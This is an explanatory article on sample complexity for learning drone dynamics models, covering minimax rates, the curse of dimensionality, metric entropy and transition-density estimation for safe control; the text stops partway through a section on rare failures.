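# How many samples it takes to learn an accurate dynamics model as the state dimension grows

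## What is a transition model, and when is a learned one accurate?

A transition model is a function, or a probability distribution, that gives the next state of a system from its current state and the action an agent takes. Engineers derive such models from physics where they can. When the physics is too complicated or some quantity is unknown, they fit the model to recorded data. Using a fitted model to plan is a form of model-based reinforcement learning. The amount of data needed to fit an accurate model can grow steeply with the number of state variables, exponentially for some classes of system and polynomially for others. This difference matters most for agents that must stay safe, because a wrong prediction can cause a collision and the agent must collect its data without colliding.

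### States, actions and the next state

The state is a list of numbers that, together with the action, suffices to predict what comes next. A drone makes a convenient example. Yuan, Hall and colleagues (2021), in *safe-control-gym*, a suite of simulated test problems, include a simplified drone that moves only in a vertical plane. Its state has six variables: horizontal position, height, the two matching velocities, the pitch angle θ and the rate at which θ changes. The actions are two thrusts, T₁ and T₂, one from each pair of motors. With mass m, gravity g, moment arm ℓ and moment of inertia I, the equations of motion are:

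- horizontal acceleration = sin θ · (T₁ + T₂) / m
- vertical acceleration = cos θ · (T₁ + T₂) / m − g
- pitch acceleration = (T₂ − T₁) · ℓ / I

A computer that controls the drone at fixed intervals uses the step-by-step version, x' = f(x, u) + w, where x is the whole state, u is the action, x' is the state one interval later, and w is noise such as a gust. The state dimension n_x is 6. The input dimension d, which counts both state and action variables, is 8.

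A drone that moves freely in space needs more variables. *Improving the Resilience of Quadrotors in Underground Environments* (2025) uses 12 state variables (three each for position, velocity, rotation angle and angular velocity) and four rotor speeds, so d = 16. The count depends partly on which quantities are included in the state and how orientation is represented. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses 10 state variables, because it treats the rotation rates as commands and stores the orientation as four numbers. *SkyJEPA* (2026), which learns f from data, uses 18 because it stores all nine entries of a rotation matrix. A rotation has only three degrees of freedom in any representation, so n_x can be larger without there being more to learn.

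A function plus noise is sometimes too crude a model. Turbulence may be stronger near the floor than higher up, for example, so the spread of the next state depends on the current one. A transition distribution, p(x' | x, u), is the general form, and it gives a probability to every possible next state. *Learning Markov Processes as Sum-of-Square Forms for Analytical Belief Propagation* (2026) fits a transition distribution for a six-variable planar drone under a fixed controller, using 40,000 data points and a model with 986 parameters.

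The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes a simple loop for planning with such a model, which is to gather data, fit the model, and use it to choose a sequence of actions. The book warns that model errors are especially harmful inside an optimiser. A planner compares many action sequences and keeps the one with the best predicted outcome, so it tends to pick sequences for which the model's predictions are too optimistic. Most engineers, though, already know something about the system's dynamics. In *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026) write the model as a known part from physics plus a learned correction, which is often smaller and easier to learn than the full dynamics.

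### Average error and uniform error

The one-step error ε is the distance between the predicted next state and the true one. If the model predicts a distribution, the error is a distance between distributions. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi, Misra and Littman, 2018) uses the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. If the true system jumps left or right by 1.0 at random, and the model's jumps are 1.1, the Wasserstein distance is 0.1. Total variation, another common choice, would be 1, its maximum, the same as for a useless model.

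A model's error varies across states and actions, and there are two common ways to summarize it. The average error weights each state by how often it occurs in the data, while the uniform error is the largest error anywhere in a region. Suppose a drone logs 10,000 transitions, ten of them within 10 cm of the floor, and a model predicts the next vertical velocity perfectly except near the floor, where it is wrong by 0.5 m/s. The average error is only 0.0005 m/s, but the uniform error is 0.5 m/s, and it occurs where the drone lands. New test data from similar flights would hardly expose the problem, because only about one transition in a thousand would be near the floor.

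Something similar happens with real drones. Near the ground, airflow from the rotors adds lift, and *Neural Lander* (Shi, Shi and colleagues, 2018) trained a neural network to predict the extra force. The network minimised its average error over one continuous 350-second flight by an expert pilot. In the paper's stability theorem, however, the drone's position error shrinks to a ball whose radius is proportional to the largest model error over a whole region of states and controls. The paper connects the two kinds of model error with an assumption, which it supports by citing the finding that networks generalise well to new inputs from almost the same distribution, but that finding is evidence about average error. The pilot's flight contained no vertical speeds between −2 and −1 m/s, so the data don't bound the error there. The controller did work in tests, cutting a 0.13 m height error at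 landing to zero. This is good evidence for the model along the paths the drone flew, but weaker evidence for the bound in the theorem.

### Counting samples

A sample is one observed transition, consisting of a state, an action and the state that followed. How the samples are collected matters as well as how many there are. In a simulator, the learner may be able to place the drone in any state and apply any action. Much of statistics instead assumes that each state and action pair is drawn independently from a fixed distribution that the learner does not control. A real drone mostly provides one continuous trajectory, in which each state depends on the previous one and the learner chooses only the thrusts. The learner can therefore collect data on a fast descent near the floor only by flying the drone through one.

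*Statistical Learning Theory for Control* (Tsiamis, Ziemann and colleagues, 2022) formally defines sample complexity. For a given class of systems, accuracy ε and failure probability δ, a method's sample complexity is the smallest number N such that, with N or more samples, the probability that its error is ε or more is at most δ for every system in the class. The definition covers every system because a method that ignores the data and always gives the same answer would need no samples on a single system where that answer is right.

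Their simplest example has one state variable and no action: x' = a·x + w, with a unknown, |a| < 1 and noise of variance 1. Least squares recovers a from a single trajectory. After a short initial period, the number of samples it needs is proportional to (1 − a²)/ε² · log(1/δ), where ε is the error allowed in a and δ is the probability of exceeding it. For a = 0.5, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the large-sample normal approximation gives about 2,000 samples. Halving ε raises that to about 8,000, while cutting δ tenfold raises it only to about 3,250.

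A result of this kind is an upper bound, meaning that some method, here least squares, succeeds with that many samples. A lower bound means that with fewer than a certain number of samples, every possible method fails on at least one system in the class. When the two bounds match up to a constant factor, they determine the minimax rate, the best worst-case error that any method can guarantee with N samples, up to that factor. An upper bound that grows exponentially with dimension may only reflect an inefficient method or a loose proof. An exponential lower bound means that no method can avoid exponential growth for the class as a whole, though a particular drone may also belong to a smaller class that is easier to learn.

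### How rich is the class of possible systems?

The answer depends on what the learner assumes about f. A very weak assumption is that f does not change too fast. The Lipschitz constant L of f is the smallest number such that moving the input by any distance moves the output by at most L times that distance. For f(x) = 3x, L is 3. For a planar drone whose total thrust equals its weight, with a time step of 0.02 seconds, changing the pitch by one radian changes the next horizontal velocity by at most 0.02 × 9.81, or about 0.2 m/s, so L is about 0.2 in that direction.

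A bound on how fast a function can change makes it possible to use errors at data points to limit the error over a whole region. *Planning with Learned Dynamics* (2020) applies such a bound to the difference between the true and learned dynamics. The error at a new point is at most the error at a nearby training point, plus the difference's Lipschitz constant times the distance between the points. In a one-dimensional example, a constant of 0.1919 gives an error of at most 0.1859 everywhere from −1 to 2. Without a limit on how fast f can change, the data would not bound the error between samples.

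The smoothness order β is roughly the number of bounded derivatives a function has. The function |x| has β = 1 because its slope jumps at zero, while x·|x| has β = 2. All derivatives of sin θ are bounded, so it satisfies the condition for any β. The dynamics of a drone hitting the floor do not reach β = 1, because the drone's velocity changes abruptly on contact.

The size of a class of functions can be measured by its covering number, the smallest number of functions needed for every member of the class to lie within ε of one of them. The logarithm of the covering number is the metric entropy, which in base 2 is the number of bits needed to specify a member to accuracy ε. *Deep Neural Network Approximation Theory* (2019) gives the example of the family 1 − e^(−θx), where x runs from 0 to 1 and θ is one unknown number between 0 and 1. Covering this family takes at most 1/(2ε) + 2 functions,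 which for ε = 0.1 is seven functions, or just under 3 bits. For the class of all functions of d variables on the unit cube with Lipschitz constant L, the metric entropy grows like (L/ε)^d, and this growth is the source of exponential lower bounds on the number of samples. With L = 1 and ε = 0.1, and ignoring constant factors, the metric entropy is 10⁸ bits for the planar drone's eight inputs and 10¹⁶ bits for the full drone's sixteen.

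These figures measure the distance between two functions by their largest gap. *Entropy and Learning of Lipschitz Functions under Log-Concave Measures* (2025) uses the root-mean-square gap over a distribution of inputs. The root-mean-square gap is never larger than the largest gap, so a cover never needs more functions and may need far fewer.

### Samples and computation

Sample complexity does not measure computing time, which can also grow quickly with the state dimension. For instance, Hamilton-Jacobi reachability uses a grid over the state space to compute the largest set of states from which a system can stay safe. Schoellig and colleagues note that the computation required grows exponentially with n_x. With 50 grid points per variable, the grid has 1.6 × 10¹⁰ points for the planar drone and 2.4 × 10²⁰ for the full drone. The method involves no learning, since it assumes that f is already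 known.

A different algorithm can sometimes avoid such heavy computation. *GPU-Parallel Linearization Error Bounds for Real-Time Robust Optimal Control* (Fang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) replaces the dynamics with a linear approximation along one planned trajectory and bounds the resulting error. The method handles systems with up to 168 state variables and runs up to 67 times a second, with a formal guarantee. That guarantee holds only within a tube around the trajectory, and only for the given model. A lower bound on samples, however, applies to every learning algorithm, even one with unlimited computing power.

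### What counts as safe

Control engineers usually write a safety requirement as g(x, u) ≤ 0 at every step. In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, the drone must never fly above 3 m, so g is its height in metres minus 3. Reinforcement learning researchers more often limit an expected cost, which is the total penalty for unsafe steps, averaged over many runs. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists seven common forms, including these two.

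An expected-cost constraint can allow a drone that an every-step constraint rules out. Suppose each step above the ceiling costs 1 and the budget is 0.1 per flight. A drone that breaks the ceiling for ten steps in one flight out of a hundred has an expected cost of exactly 0.1, so it meets the first constraint but not the second.

Limiting the expected number of unsafe steps also limits the probability of ever being unsafe, because that probability is at most the expected number. A budget of 0.1 therefore guarantees that at most 10% of flights contain a violation (in the example the true figure is 1%, so the guarantee is loose). *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a similar result for costs that count less the later they occur. Meeting the cost limit implies meeting the probability limit, up to a small correction for the discounting, but a policy can meet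 the probability limit and still break the cost limit. Safety is harder to guarantee with certainty because a gust with a Gaussian distribution has no maximum size, so guarantees either assume a bound on the noise or accept a small failure probability.

*State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) separates methods that are safe once training has converged from those that are safe throughout training. Safety throughout training, called safe exploration, is much harder to achieve because the agent must respect the constraint while its model is still poor.

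A safe controller must also keep the drone within a set of states from which it can go on satisfying the constraint forever, and finding that set requires prediction. For example, a drone at 2.9 m that is climbing at 2 m/s is still under the ceiling, but it has enough speed to rise another 20 cm even with its motors off, so it will hit the ceiling.

Safety depends on model accuracy because a controller that checks an action by simulating it gets a result that holds for the real drone only as far as the model is right. *Probabilistic model predictive safety certification for learning-based control* (2019) requires the model error to lie inside a known set with a given probability. If the predicted peak height can be off by 10 cm, the planner has to treat the ceiling as if it were at 2.9 m, and if it can be off by a metre, a third of the room is out of bounds. If the error bound is wrong, the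 safety certificate is invalid, however small the average error. One-step errors can also grow over a long plan. An expected-cost limit tolerates a model that is wrong in rare places, provided the resulting accidents are rare and minor enough. A constraint that must hold at every step calls for something closer to uniform accuracy over all the states the drone might reach, including those just under the ceiling or just above the floor at speed, where collecting a single sample risks a crash.

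## Why do sample needs grow exponentially when only smoothness is assumed?

If we rescale each of a transition model's d inputs to run from 0 to 1, the possible inputs fill a d-dimensional unit cube. Cutting every side into tenths gives 10 cells for one input, 100 for two and 10^d for d. The planar drone's eight inputs give 10⁸ cells, and the full drone's sixteen give 10¹⁶. A drone that logs 50 transitions a second, each in a new cell, would need 23 days to visit 10⁸ cells and about six million years to visit 10¹⁶.

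Richard Bellman, who founded dynamic programming, coined "curse of dimensionality" in the 1950s for this kind of growth. Dynamic programming finds good actions by computing the best achievable outcome from every state, and the obvious way to store those outcomes is in a table. Bellman and Dreyfus (1959) show in *Functional Approximations and Dynamic Programming* that with M values for each of n_x variables, the table has M^n_x entries. With M = 100, a table for three variables already exceeded the fast memory of their computers.

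They proposed storing a polynomial instead of a table. In five variables, the table has 10¹⁰ entries, while a polynomial of degree 5 has 252 coefficients and one of degree 10 has 3,003. The saving assumes that a low-degree polynomial comes close to the true function. They tested this numerically in only one variable, where the polynomial and the table agreed to within 0.02. The five-variable figures are only counts of coefficients and don't show that so few would be accurate enough.

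Bellman was limited by memory, and he already knew his system's dynamics. Mathematicians now use "curse of dimensionality" in a stronger sense. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Curse of dimension* applies it to problems where the work required grows exponentially with the number of variables for every possible algorithm. Approximating a general function is one such problem, but convex optimisation and solving ordinary differential equations are not, so a large number of variables does not produce the curse by itself. Counting grid cells doesn't prove that a problem has the curse, because a clever learner might not need to visit every cell.

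### A bump in one cell

The proof that a learner needs to visit every cell starts with two candidate functions, one that is zero everywhere and one that is zero except for a bump in a single cell of width h. (These functions can stand for the unknown correction to a physics model, where zero means the physics is exactly right.) If the only assumption about f is a Lipschitz constant L, the bump can be a tent with sides of slope L and height Lh, ignoring a factor of two. A bump of height ε therefore needs a cell of width h = ε/L, and the cube contains (1/h)^d = (L/ε)^d such cells.

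Suppose first that the samples have no noise. If the learner skips one cell, the flat function and the function with a bump in that cell produce exactly the same data. Any prediction at the centre of that cell is then wrong by at least ε/2 for one of the two functions. The learner therefore needs a sample in every cell, and N is of order (L/ε)^d. Choosing each sample based on earlier ones doesn't help, because zeros in the cells already sampled don't show which of the remaining cells has the bump.

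Noise makes each cell more expensive. If every measurement has noise with standard deviation σ, the average of k measurements has standard deviation σ/√k. To tell a bump of height ε from zero, the learner needs σ/√k to be no larger than about ε, so k must be about σ²/ε². For σ = 1 and ε = 0.1 that is 100 samples. The bump could be in any cell, so the learner must spend this many samples in all of them:

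N ≈ (L/ε)^d · σ²/ε² = σ² L^d ε^−(d+2)

When σ is smaller than ε, one sample per cell is enough and the noise-free count applies. A better sensor can therefore remove the factor σ²/ε², but not the exponential factor.

### Local averaging needs no more than this

*Topics in Non-Parametric Statistics*, Nemirovski's lectures on estimating unknown functions from noisy data, describes a simple method that achieves the same count. The method predicts f at a point by averaging the samples in a small window around that point. A wider window averages out more of the noise, but f varies more across it. For a window of width h, the variation causes an error of about Lh. The window contains about N·h^d of the N samples, so the noise causes an error of about σ/√(N·h^d). The best width makes these errors equal.

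With one input, L = σ = 1 and 1,000 samples, the best width is 0.1. The window contains 100 samples, and both errors are 0.1. With six inputs and the same 1,000 samples, the best window covers 42% of the range of every input. It contains five or six samples, and the error is about 0.42. To reduce the error to 0.1, the window must again be 0.1 wide. It then fills a millionth of the cube, so putting 100 samples in it takes 10⁸ samples in total. The bump argument gives the same number, so the lower and upper bounds agree up to constant factors and determine the minimax rate.

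### Smoother functions

A function with more bounded derivatives has less room for a narrow bump. If the smoothness order is β, a bump of width h can rise only to about L·h^β, where L now bounds how fast the highest derivatives change. A bump of height 0.1 can be 0.1 wide when β = 1 and L = 1, but it must be about 0.56 wide when β = 4. In twelve dimensions the cube then has room for about 1,000 such bumps instead of 10¹². Repeating the count with the wider cells gives

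N ≈ σ² L^(d/β) ε^−(2+d/β)

for noisy samples, and (L/ε)^(d/β) for noise-free ones.

*Optimal Global Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Regression* (Stone, 1982) established that, with noisy data, the best possible error shrinks as N^(−β/(2β+d)), which is the same relation solved for ε. Nemirovski achieves this rate by fitting a polynomial in each window instead of taking a plain average, which does not account for the extra derivatives. For β = 4 the polynomial is a cubic.

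Stone's theorem also covers the derivatives of f, which matter to any controller that linearizes its model. The error in a derivative of order m shrinks as N^−(β−m)/(2β+d). With six inputs and β = 2, reaching an error of 0.1 takes about 10⁵ samples for f itself and about 10¹⁰ for its first derivatives.

The following table gives N for ε = 0.1, with L, σ and all other constants set to 1.

| Inputs d | β = 1, no noise | β = 1 | β = 2 | β = 4 |
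|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10² | 10⁴ | 10³ | 3 × 10² |
| 6 | 10⁶ | 10⁸ | 10⁵ | 3 × 10³ |
| 8 (planar drone) | 10⁸ | 10¹⁰ | 10⁶ | 10⁴ |
| 12 | 10¹² | 10¹⁴ | 10⁸ | 10⁵ |
| 16 (full drone) | 10¹⁶ | 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁰ | 10⁶ |

At 50 samples a second, collecting 10⁵ samples takes 33 minutes and collecting 10¹⁴ takes about 63,000 years. Both figures are for twelve inputs and the same accuracy, and only the assumed smoothness differs. Smoothness also affects how many more samples are needed to improve accuracy. Halving ε multiplies N by 2¹⁴, or about 16,000, when β = 1, but only by 2⁵, or 32, when β = 4. For any fixed β, the exponent still grows linearly with d.

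### What the constants hide

With many inputs, the constants can matter as much as the exponent. For β = 1, the number of samples grows as L^d, where L is the Lipschitz constant. With eight inputs, σ = 1 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives about 26,000 samples for L = 0.2, 10¹⁰ for L = 1 and 2.6 × 10¹² for L = 2. Shortening the time step lowers L, because the state changes less from one step to the next, but it also lowers the error ε that a planner can tolerate in each step, because the planner needs more steps to cover the same time. L/ε therefore stays about the same.

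The rate leaves out other factors that depend on d and β, and these can be large, as the case with twelve inputs and β = 4 shows. The table's figure of 10⁵ comes from windows that each cover a thousandth of the cube and contain 100 samples. But a cubic polynomial in twelve variables has 455 coefficients, so fitting one takes at least 455 samples per window, or 455,000 in total. Nemirovski's version of the method places its samples on a regular grid and requires every window to be at least five grid spacings wide. This takes nine grid points along each side of the cube, or 9¹² (about 3 × 10¹¹) samples. A less rigid arrangement could need far fewer, but the table's 10⁵ still only shows how N scales with ε and is not an estimate of how much data to collect.

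The number of outputs affects sample needs much less than the number of inputs does. A transition model for the planar drone has to predict six numbers, but every sample contains all six, so we can fit each one separately with the same data.

### Average error is almost as expensive

The single-bump argument proves the bound for uniform error, because missing the bump makes the largest error ε, but it gives almost no information about average error. With six inputs, missing a bump of height 0.1 in one of 10⁶ cells adds less than 10⁻⁷ to the average error.

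Nemirovski's argument for average error therefore puts a bump in every cell, pointing either up or down, which gives 2^K possible functions for K cells. A learner with far fewer than σ²/ε² samples per cell can do little better than guess the directions, so it gets a sizeable share of them wrong. In those cells its error is about ε, so its average error over the cube is also of order ε. The required N has the same exponent as before.

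Guaranteeing a small uniform error requires more samples by a logarithmic factor, because the learner must be right in every cell at once. Among a million cells, noise will make a few flat ones appear to have a bump, and the learner needs more samples in each cell to rule that out. In Stone's result, N/log N replaces N. For six inputs, β = 1 and ε = 0.1, this raises the requirement from 10⁸ samples to about 2 × 10⁹.

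A factor of twenty is small next to the effect of dimension, so the number of samples needed still grows exponentially even if only the average error must be small. This comparison assumes the samples cover the cube evenly. When they cluster along a drone's usual paths, the two errors can differ far more.

### The same exponent from metric entropy

Counting information leads to the same rate and also works for classes that have nothing to do with bumps. The metric entropy of the smooth class is of order (L/ε)^(d/β) bits, and each noisy sample supplies only a small part of that information. If two candidate functions differ by ε at the sampled point, one measurement provides at most about ε²/(2σ²) units of information for telling them apart. For σ = 1 and ε = 0.1, this is 0.007 bits. Dividing the information required by the information per sample gives

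N ≈ metric entropy × σ²/ε²

For the planar drone with β = 1, 10⁸ bits require about 10¹⁰ samples, as in the table.

Fano's inequality, a theorem from information theory, makes this argument rigorous. Suppose a list contains many candidate functions, all at least 2ε apart, and one of them, f, generated the data. A method that always estimated f to within less than ε could identify it, since no other candidate would be as close to the estimate. By the inequality, no method can identify the right candidate even half of the time unless the data contain about half the information needed to name one item on the list. A method with less data must therefore have an error of order ε on at least some of the candidates.

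In general, if the metric entropy grows as ε^−q, the best achievable error from N independent samples shrinks as N^−1/(2+q). Setting q = d/β recovers Stone's rate. *Single Trajectory Nonparametric Learning of Nonlinear Dynamics* (Ziemann, Sandberg and Matni, 2022) applies this rule to dynamics of the form x' = f(x) + w and obtains the same rate from a single trajectory when the system is stable enough and q is below 2.

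They also treat classes with a fixed number p of unknown parameters. The metric entropy of such a class grows only as p·log(1/ε), so N is of order p·σ²/ε², up to logarithmic factors. The state dimension can still affect N through p, but it no longer appears in the exponent of ε. Exponential growth thus results from the number of functions the assumptions allow. Smoothness alone allows a separate adjustment in every cell, and the learner needs samples to estimate each one.

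### From the model to good actions

An agent learns a model to choose actions, so it might not need an accurate f. Results on planning suggest that this doesn't help much in the worst case. *The Complexity of Dynamic Programming* (Chow and Tsitsiklis, 1989) studies how much work it takes to compute the value function, the lowest total cost achievable from each state, to within ε. It assumes only that the costs and the transition density are Lipschitz. The algorithm can query an oracle for the exact probability density of moving from any state to any next state under any action. This density is a function of 2n_x + m variables, where m is the number of action variables, which comes to 14 for the planar drone.

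Chow and Tsitsiklis also hide changes in cells that the algorithm has not queried. They start from a system in which every next state is equally likely, whatever the agent does, and the cost is the first state variable. If an algorithm has queried no more than a quarter of the cells, then for at least half of the state cells there is some action for which at least half of the next-state cells are unqueried. In those unqueried cells, they add small pyramids to the density where the next state is low-cost and subtract equal pyramids where it is high-cost. Every query would have returned the same answer in the altered system, but an agent there can reach low-cost states more often, so its true costs are lower. The algorithm gives the same answer for both systems, so it must be wrong about at least one of them.

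The resulting bound depends on the discount factor α, a number below 1 that multiplies the weight of a cost for each step of delay. The number of queries is at least of order (1/((1−α)ε))^(2n_x+m) if the influence of the starting state fades quickly. Without that condition, (1−α)² replaces (1−α). The closer α is to 1, the further ahead the agent plans and the more a small error in the density matters. Discretising the state space on a grid achieves both bounds up to constant factors, so Bellman's tables are close to optimal for this class.

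This is a bound on computation that applies even when the dynamics are fully known. A query returns an exact probability, which no single flight can reveal, so the bound doesn't translate directly into a number of samples. It also concerns the value function, not the choice of actions. The 1989 paper extended the result to near-optimal policies in a short remark. In *Errata "The Complexity of Dynamic Programming"*, Chow and Tsitsiklis (2007) acknowledged that the remark's argument was insufficient but still considered the claim very likely true.

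*Projection by Convolution* (Maran, Metelli and colleagues, 2024) studies how many samples it takes to find a near-optimal policy when the learner can draw a random next state from any state and action it chooses. Its algorithm finds a policy within ε of the best one using about ε^−(2+d/β) samples, the same exponent as for learning f. In this paper, β describes the smoothness of the step by which dynamic programming updates a value function, which is a weaker requirement than a smooth transition density. In the Lipschitz case the count is ε^−(d+2), whereas ε^−2 is enough for linear dynamics with quadratic costs.

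Maran and colleagues call their exponent optimal because it matches a lower bound for stochastic optimisation, the problem of finding the maximum of an unknown function from noisy measurements. That problem has no dynamics, and its difficulty comes from not knowing the reward, so the lower bound doesn't show how many samples an agent needs when only the dynamics are unknown.

### Are the worst cases realistic?

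These lower bounds may have little to do with practice, because the functions in their proofs are so unlike the dynamics of real machines. No engineer expects a drone's dynamics to have 10⁸ unrelated bumps, each just too small to detect above the noise.

Fano's inequality limits a method's average success over the whole family of bumpy functions, so a method that does well on a few of them must do badly on many others. The proofs therefore don't depend on finding one unusually hard function for each method. If coin tosses set the direction of each bump, any method with too few samples would probably fail.

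Replacing the worst case with a typical case is also hard, because averaging over possible systems requires a probability distribution over functions. Nemirovski uses the worst case because such infinite-dimensional classes usually have no natural probability distribution. A researcher can choose a distribution that favours simple functions, but the favourable result then depends on that choice.

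The doubt about the class itself is justified. Three short equations describe the planar drone, and their only unknowns are a few constants, such as its mass and moment of inertia. A flight at one pitch angle helps determine these constants, which then fix the behaviour at every other angle, whereas in the bump construction a sample in one cell provides no information about any other. With p = 3, σ = 1 and ε = 0.1, the parametric count is a few hundred samples, compared with 10¹⁰ for the Lipschitz class. Other kinds of structure, such as equations in which each variable depends on only a few others, can also make the class much smaller.

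The theorems imply that no method, including a neural network of any size, can guarantee an error of at most ε for every function with a given L and β unless it has the required number of samples. But a method can do well on a particular system with far less data. For example, a network could predict the dynamics of a sixteen-input drone accurately after 10⁵ samples without contradicting the lower bound. The likely explanations would be that the drone's dynamics belong to a smaller class that suits the network, or that the test flights stayed in a small part of the cube.

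Someone who relies on such a model for safety needs a reason to believe the first explanation, because real dynamics sometimes have local, bump-like features. For example, a rotorcraft descending at certain speeds sinks into its own wake and loses lift, while slower and faster descents are less affected. Shi and colleagues' training data has a gap between −2 and −1 m/s. In the middle of that gap, the nearest sample is 0.5 m/s away, so under a Lipschitz bound on the model's error, the error could be as much as 0.5·L larger there than at that sample. An engineer who wanted a tighter guarantee would have to fly in that range of speeds or give a physical reason why the airflow cannot change so much within it.

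## What does it cost to learn the whole distribution of the next state?

The sample counts so far are for learning f. A planner that must keep the chance of a crash below a limit also needs a model of how the real next states scatter around f(x, u). Whether learning this scatter takes more data depends on the noise.

### When learning f is enough

Suppose the next state is x' = f(x, u) + w, where w is noise with a known distribution. The transition distribution is then the noise distribution shifted by f(x, u), so learning it only requires estimating f by ordinary regression. If the estimate of f is off by Δ, the predicted distribution is off by exactly Δ in Wasserstein distance. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the total variation error is about 0.4·Δ/σ, or 0.04 when Δ = 0.1 and σ = 1.

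Not knowing the noise distribution need not cost much more, as long as the noise has the same shape everywhere. Sart (2012), in *Estimation of the transition density of a Markov chain*, studied systems with one state variable and no actions, where both the dynamics and the noise density are unknown. If the noise density is smooth enough, the error shrinks about as fast as if the learner had to estimate only the dynamics. A similar result holds when the size of the noise varies with the state but its shape does not. Every transition helps to determine the shape, wherever it occurred. If the dynamics and the square root of the noise density are merely Lipschitz, reaching an error of 0.1 takes about 1,000 samples, ignoring constants and logarithms. A learner that knows only how smooth the resulting transition density is needs about 10,000. (These errors are in Hellinger distance, which compares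 the square roots of two densities.)

The shape of the next-state distribution can change with the current state. In mid-air, the distribution of a drone's next velocity has a single peak, but a drone that touches the floor might stick half the time and bounce up at 0.4 m/s the other half. A model that minimises squared error predicts the mean of 0.2 m/s after contact, a velocity that never occurs. *Minimax Optimal Conditional Density Estimation under Total Variation Smoothness* (Li, Neykov and Balakrishnan, 2021) lists three cases where the mean is not enough: several separate outcomes, skewed noise, and noise that varies with the conditions. Rare events are another such case, because a gust that flips the drone once in a thousand steps barely changes the mean.

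### Why the dimension roughly doubles

Without a fixed noise shape, the learner has to estimate the whole distribution p(x' | x, u). The problem's dimension is then d + n_x, the number of inputs plus the number of next-state variables, as in Chow and Tsitsiklis's bound. This is 14 for the planar drone and 28 for the full one.

In *Adaptive estimation of the transition density of a Markov chain*, Lacour proved the minimax rate for one state variable and no actions. The data are N steps of a single trajectory whose dependence on its starting point fades quickly enough. The mean squared error of the best density estimate shrinks as N^(−2β/(2β+2)), compared with N^(−2β/(2β+1)) for a regression with one input. The histogram version of the estimator divides the range of the next state into bins and fits a separate least-squares regression for each bin to predict from the current state whether the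 next state will land there. With six next-state variables and ten bins for each, this would require a million regressions.

For n_x state variables, Sart's method has a Hellinger error of order (log N / N)^(β/(2β+2n_x)) when β is at most 1. Apart from the logarithm, this is the regression rate for 2n_x inputs. Li and colleagues proved matching upper and lower bounds for independent samples, measuring the total variation error averaged over the inputs. If the density has smoothness order β in the inputs and β′ in the next state, the count is

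N ≈ ε^−(2 + d/β + n_x/β′)

Counting cells gives the same answer for β = β′ = 1. With ε = 0.1, the planar drone's 14 variables give 10¹⁴ cells. If a cell is expected to contain k samples, the actual number fluctuates by about √k, so detecting that the density there is 10% too high requires k ≈ 100. The total is 10¹⁶ samples, compared with 10¹⁰ for learning f.

Smooth noise reduces the number of extra samples needed. With β′ = 4, the planar drone needs about 3 × 10¹¹ samples, and as β′ grows, this number approaches the number needed to learn f. However, the formula leaves out a constant that gets larger as the noise gets narrower, because a narrow peak has steep sides. In Sart's simulations with one state variable and 1,000 steps, the average squared Hellinger error was 0.018 for broad noise with one peak and 0.052 for narrow noise with two.

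Smoothness in the next state can't replace smoothness in the inputs. Li and colleagues divide the range of the current state into thin slices, and in each slice a coin toss selects one of two smooth next-state densities that average to a uniform density. If the slices are thin enough, the N samples almost certainly all fall in different slices, and the data look like data from a uniform density. The learner's worst-case error therefore stays above a fixed positive number, however large N is.

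### Wasserstein distance is cheaper

Total variation distance is the largest error a model makes in the probability of any event. Asadi and colleagues note that Wasserstein distance equals the largest error it makes in the expected value of any function with Lipschitz constant 1. If a model's Wasserstein error is ε, its estimate of the expected value of a cost function with Lipschitz constant L is therefore off by at most L·ε.

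Tang and Yang (2025), in *Minimax Optimal Rates for Regression on Manifolds and Distributions*, derived rates for a family of distances that includes both, again for independent samples and averaged over the inputs. In total variation, their result extends the formula above to β larger than 1. In Wasserstein distance, the best achievable error is of order

N^(−β/(2β+d)) + N^(−(β′+1)/(2β′ + n_x + dβ′/β))

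up to logarithms. The term on the left is the regression rate, and the term on the right is the cost of learning the density's finer detail. When β = 1, the regression term is always the larger one for a transition model, because d is at least n_x. Learning the whole distribution in Wasserstein distance then takes about as many samples as learning f. Functions with a bounded slope average over small ripples in the density, so the learner doesn't have to get every ripple right. For much smoother dynamics, the density term can be the larger one.

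The table gives N for ε = 0.1 and β = 1, with all constants set to 1.

| System | f alone | Wasserstein | Total variation, β′ = 1 | Total variation, β′ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planar drone (d = 8, n_x = 6) | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁶ | 3 × 10¹¹ |
| Full drone (d = 16, n_x = 12) | 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁸ | 10³⁰ | 10²¹ |

### Replaying recorded outcomes

A model could also store the next states it has seen and replay them at random. Suppose a simulator puts the drone in the same state N times, applies the same action each time and records the next state. The N recorded states form an empirical distribution. *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures* (2017) shows that the Wasserstein distance between this distribution and the true one shrinks at the exact rate N^(−1/n_x) if the true distribution fills all n_x dimensions and n_x is above 2. *On the rate of convergence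 in Wasserstein distance of the empirical measure* (2013) proves bounds for finite N and extends them to Markov chains.

The exponent comes from the gaps between the points. N points in a unit cube with n_x dimensions are about N^(−1/n_x) apart, and probability has to move roughly that far to fill the gaps. For six variables, a distance of 0.1 takes about 10⁶ repetitions of a single state and action, and halving the distance multiplies that by 64. (With one variable, the gaps are so small that ordinary random fluctuation, of order N^(−1/2), matters more.)

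Smoothing the recorded states helps if the true density is smooth. For a Lipschitz density in six variables, the best achievable Wasserstein error is of order N^(−1/4), so about 10⁴ repetitions are enough for an error of about 0.1. Without smoothing, the total variation distance between the recorded states and a continuous true distribution stays at 1 for every N, because a continuous distribution gives zero probability to any finite set of points.

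### Rare failures

The probability of failure is the probability that the next state lies in the unsafe region. *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* (Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli, 2025), for example, estimates the probability of being safe by integrating a learned density over the safe region. When failures are rare, this estimate can be unreliable even if the density's overall error is small.

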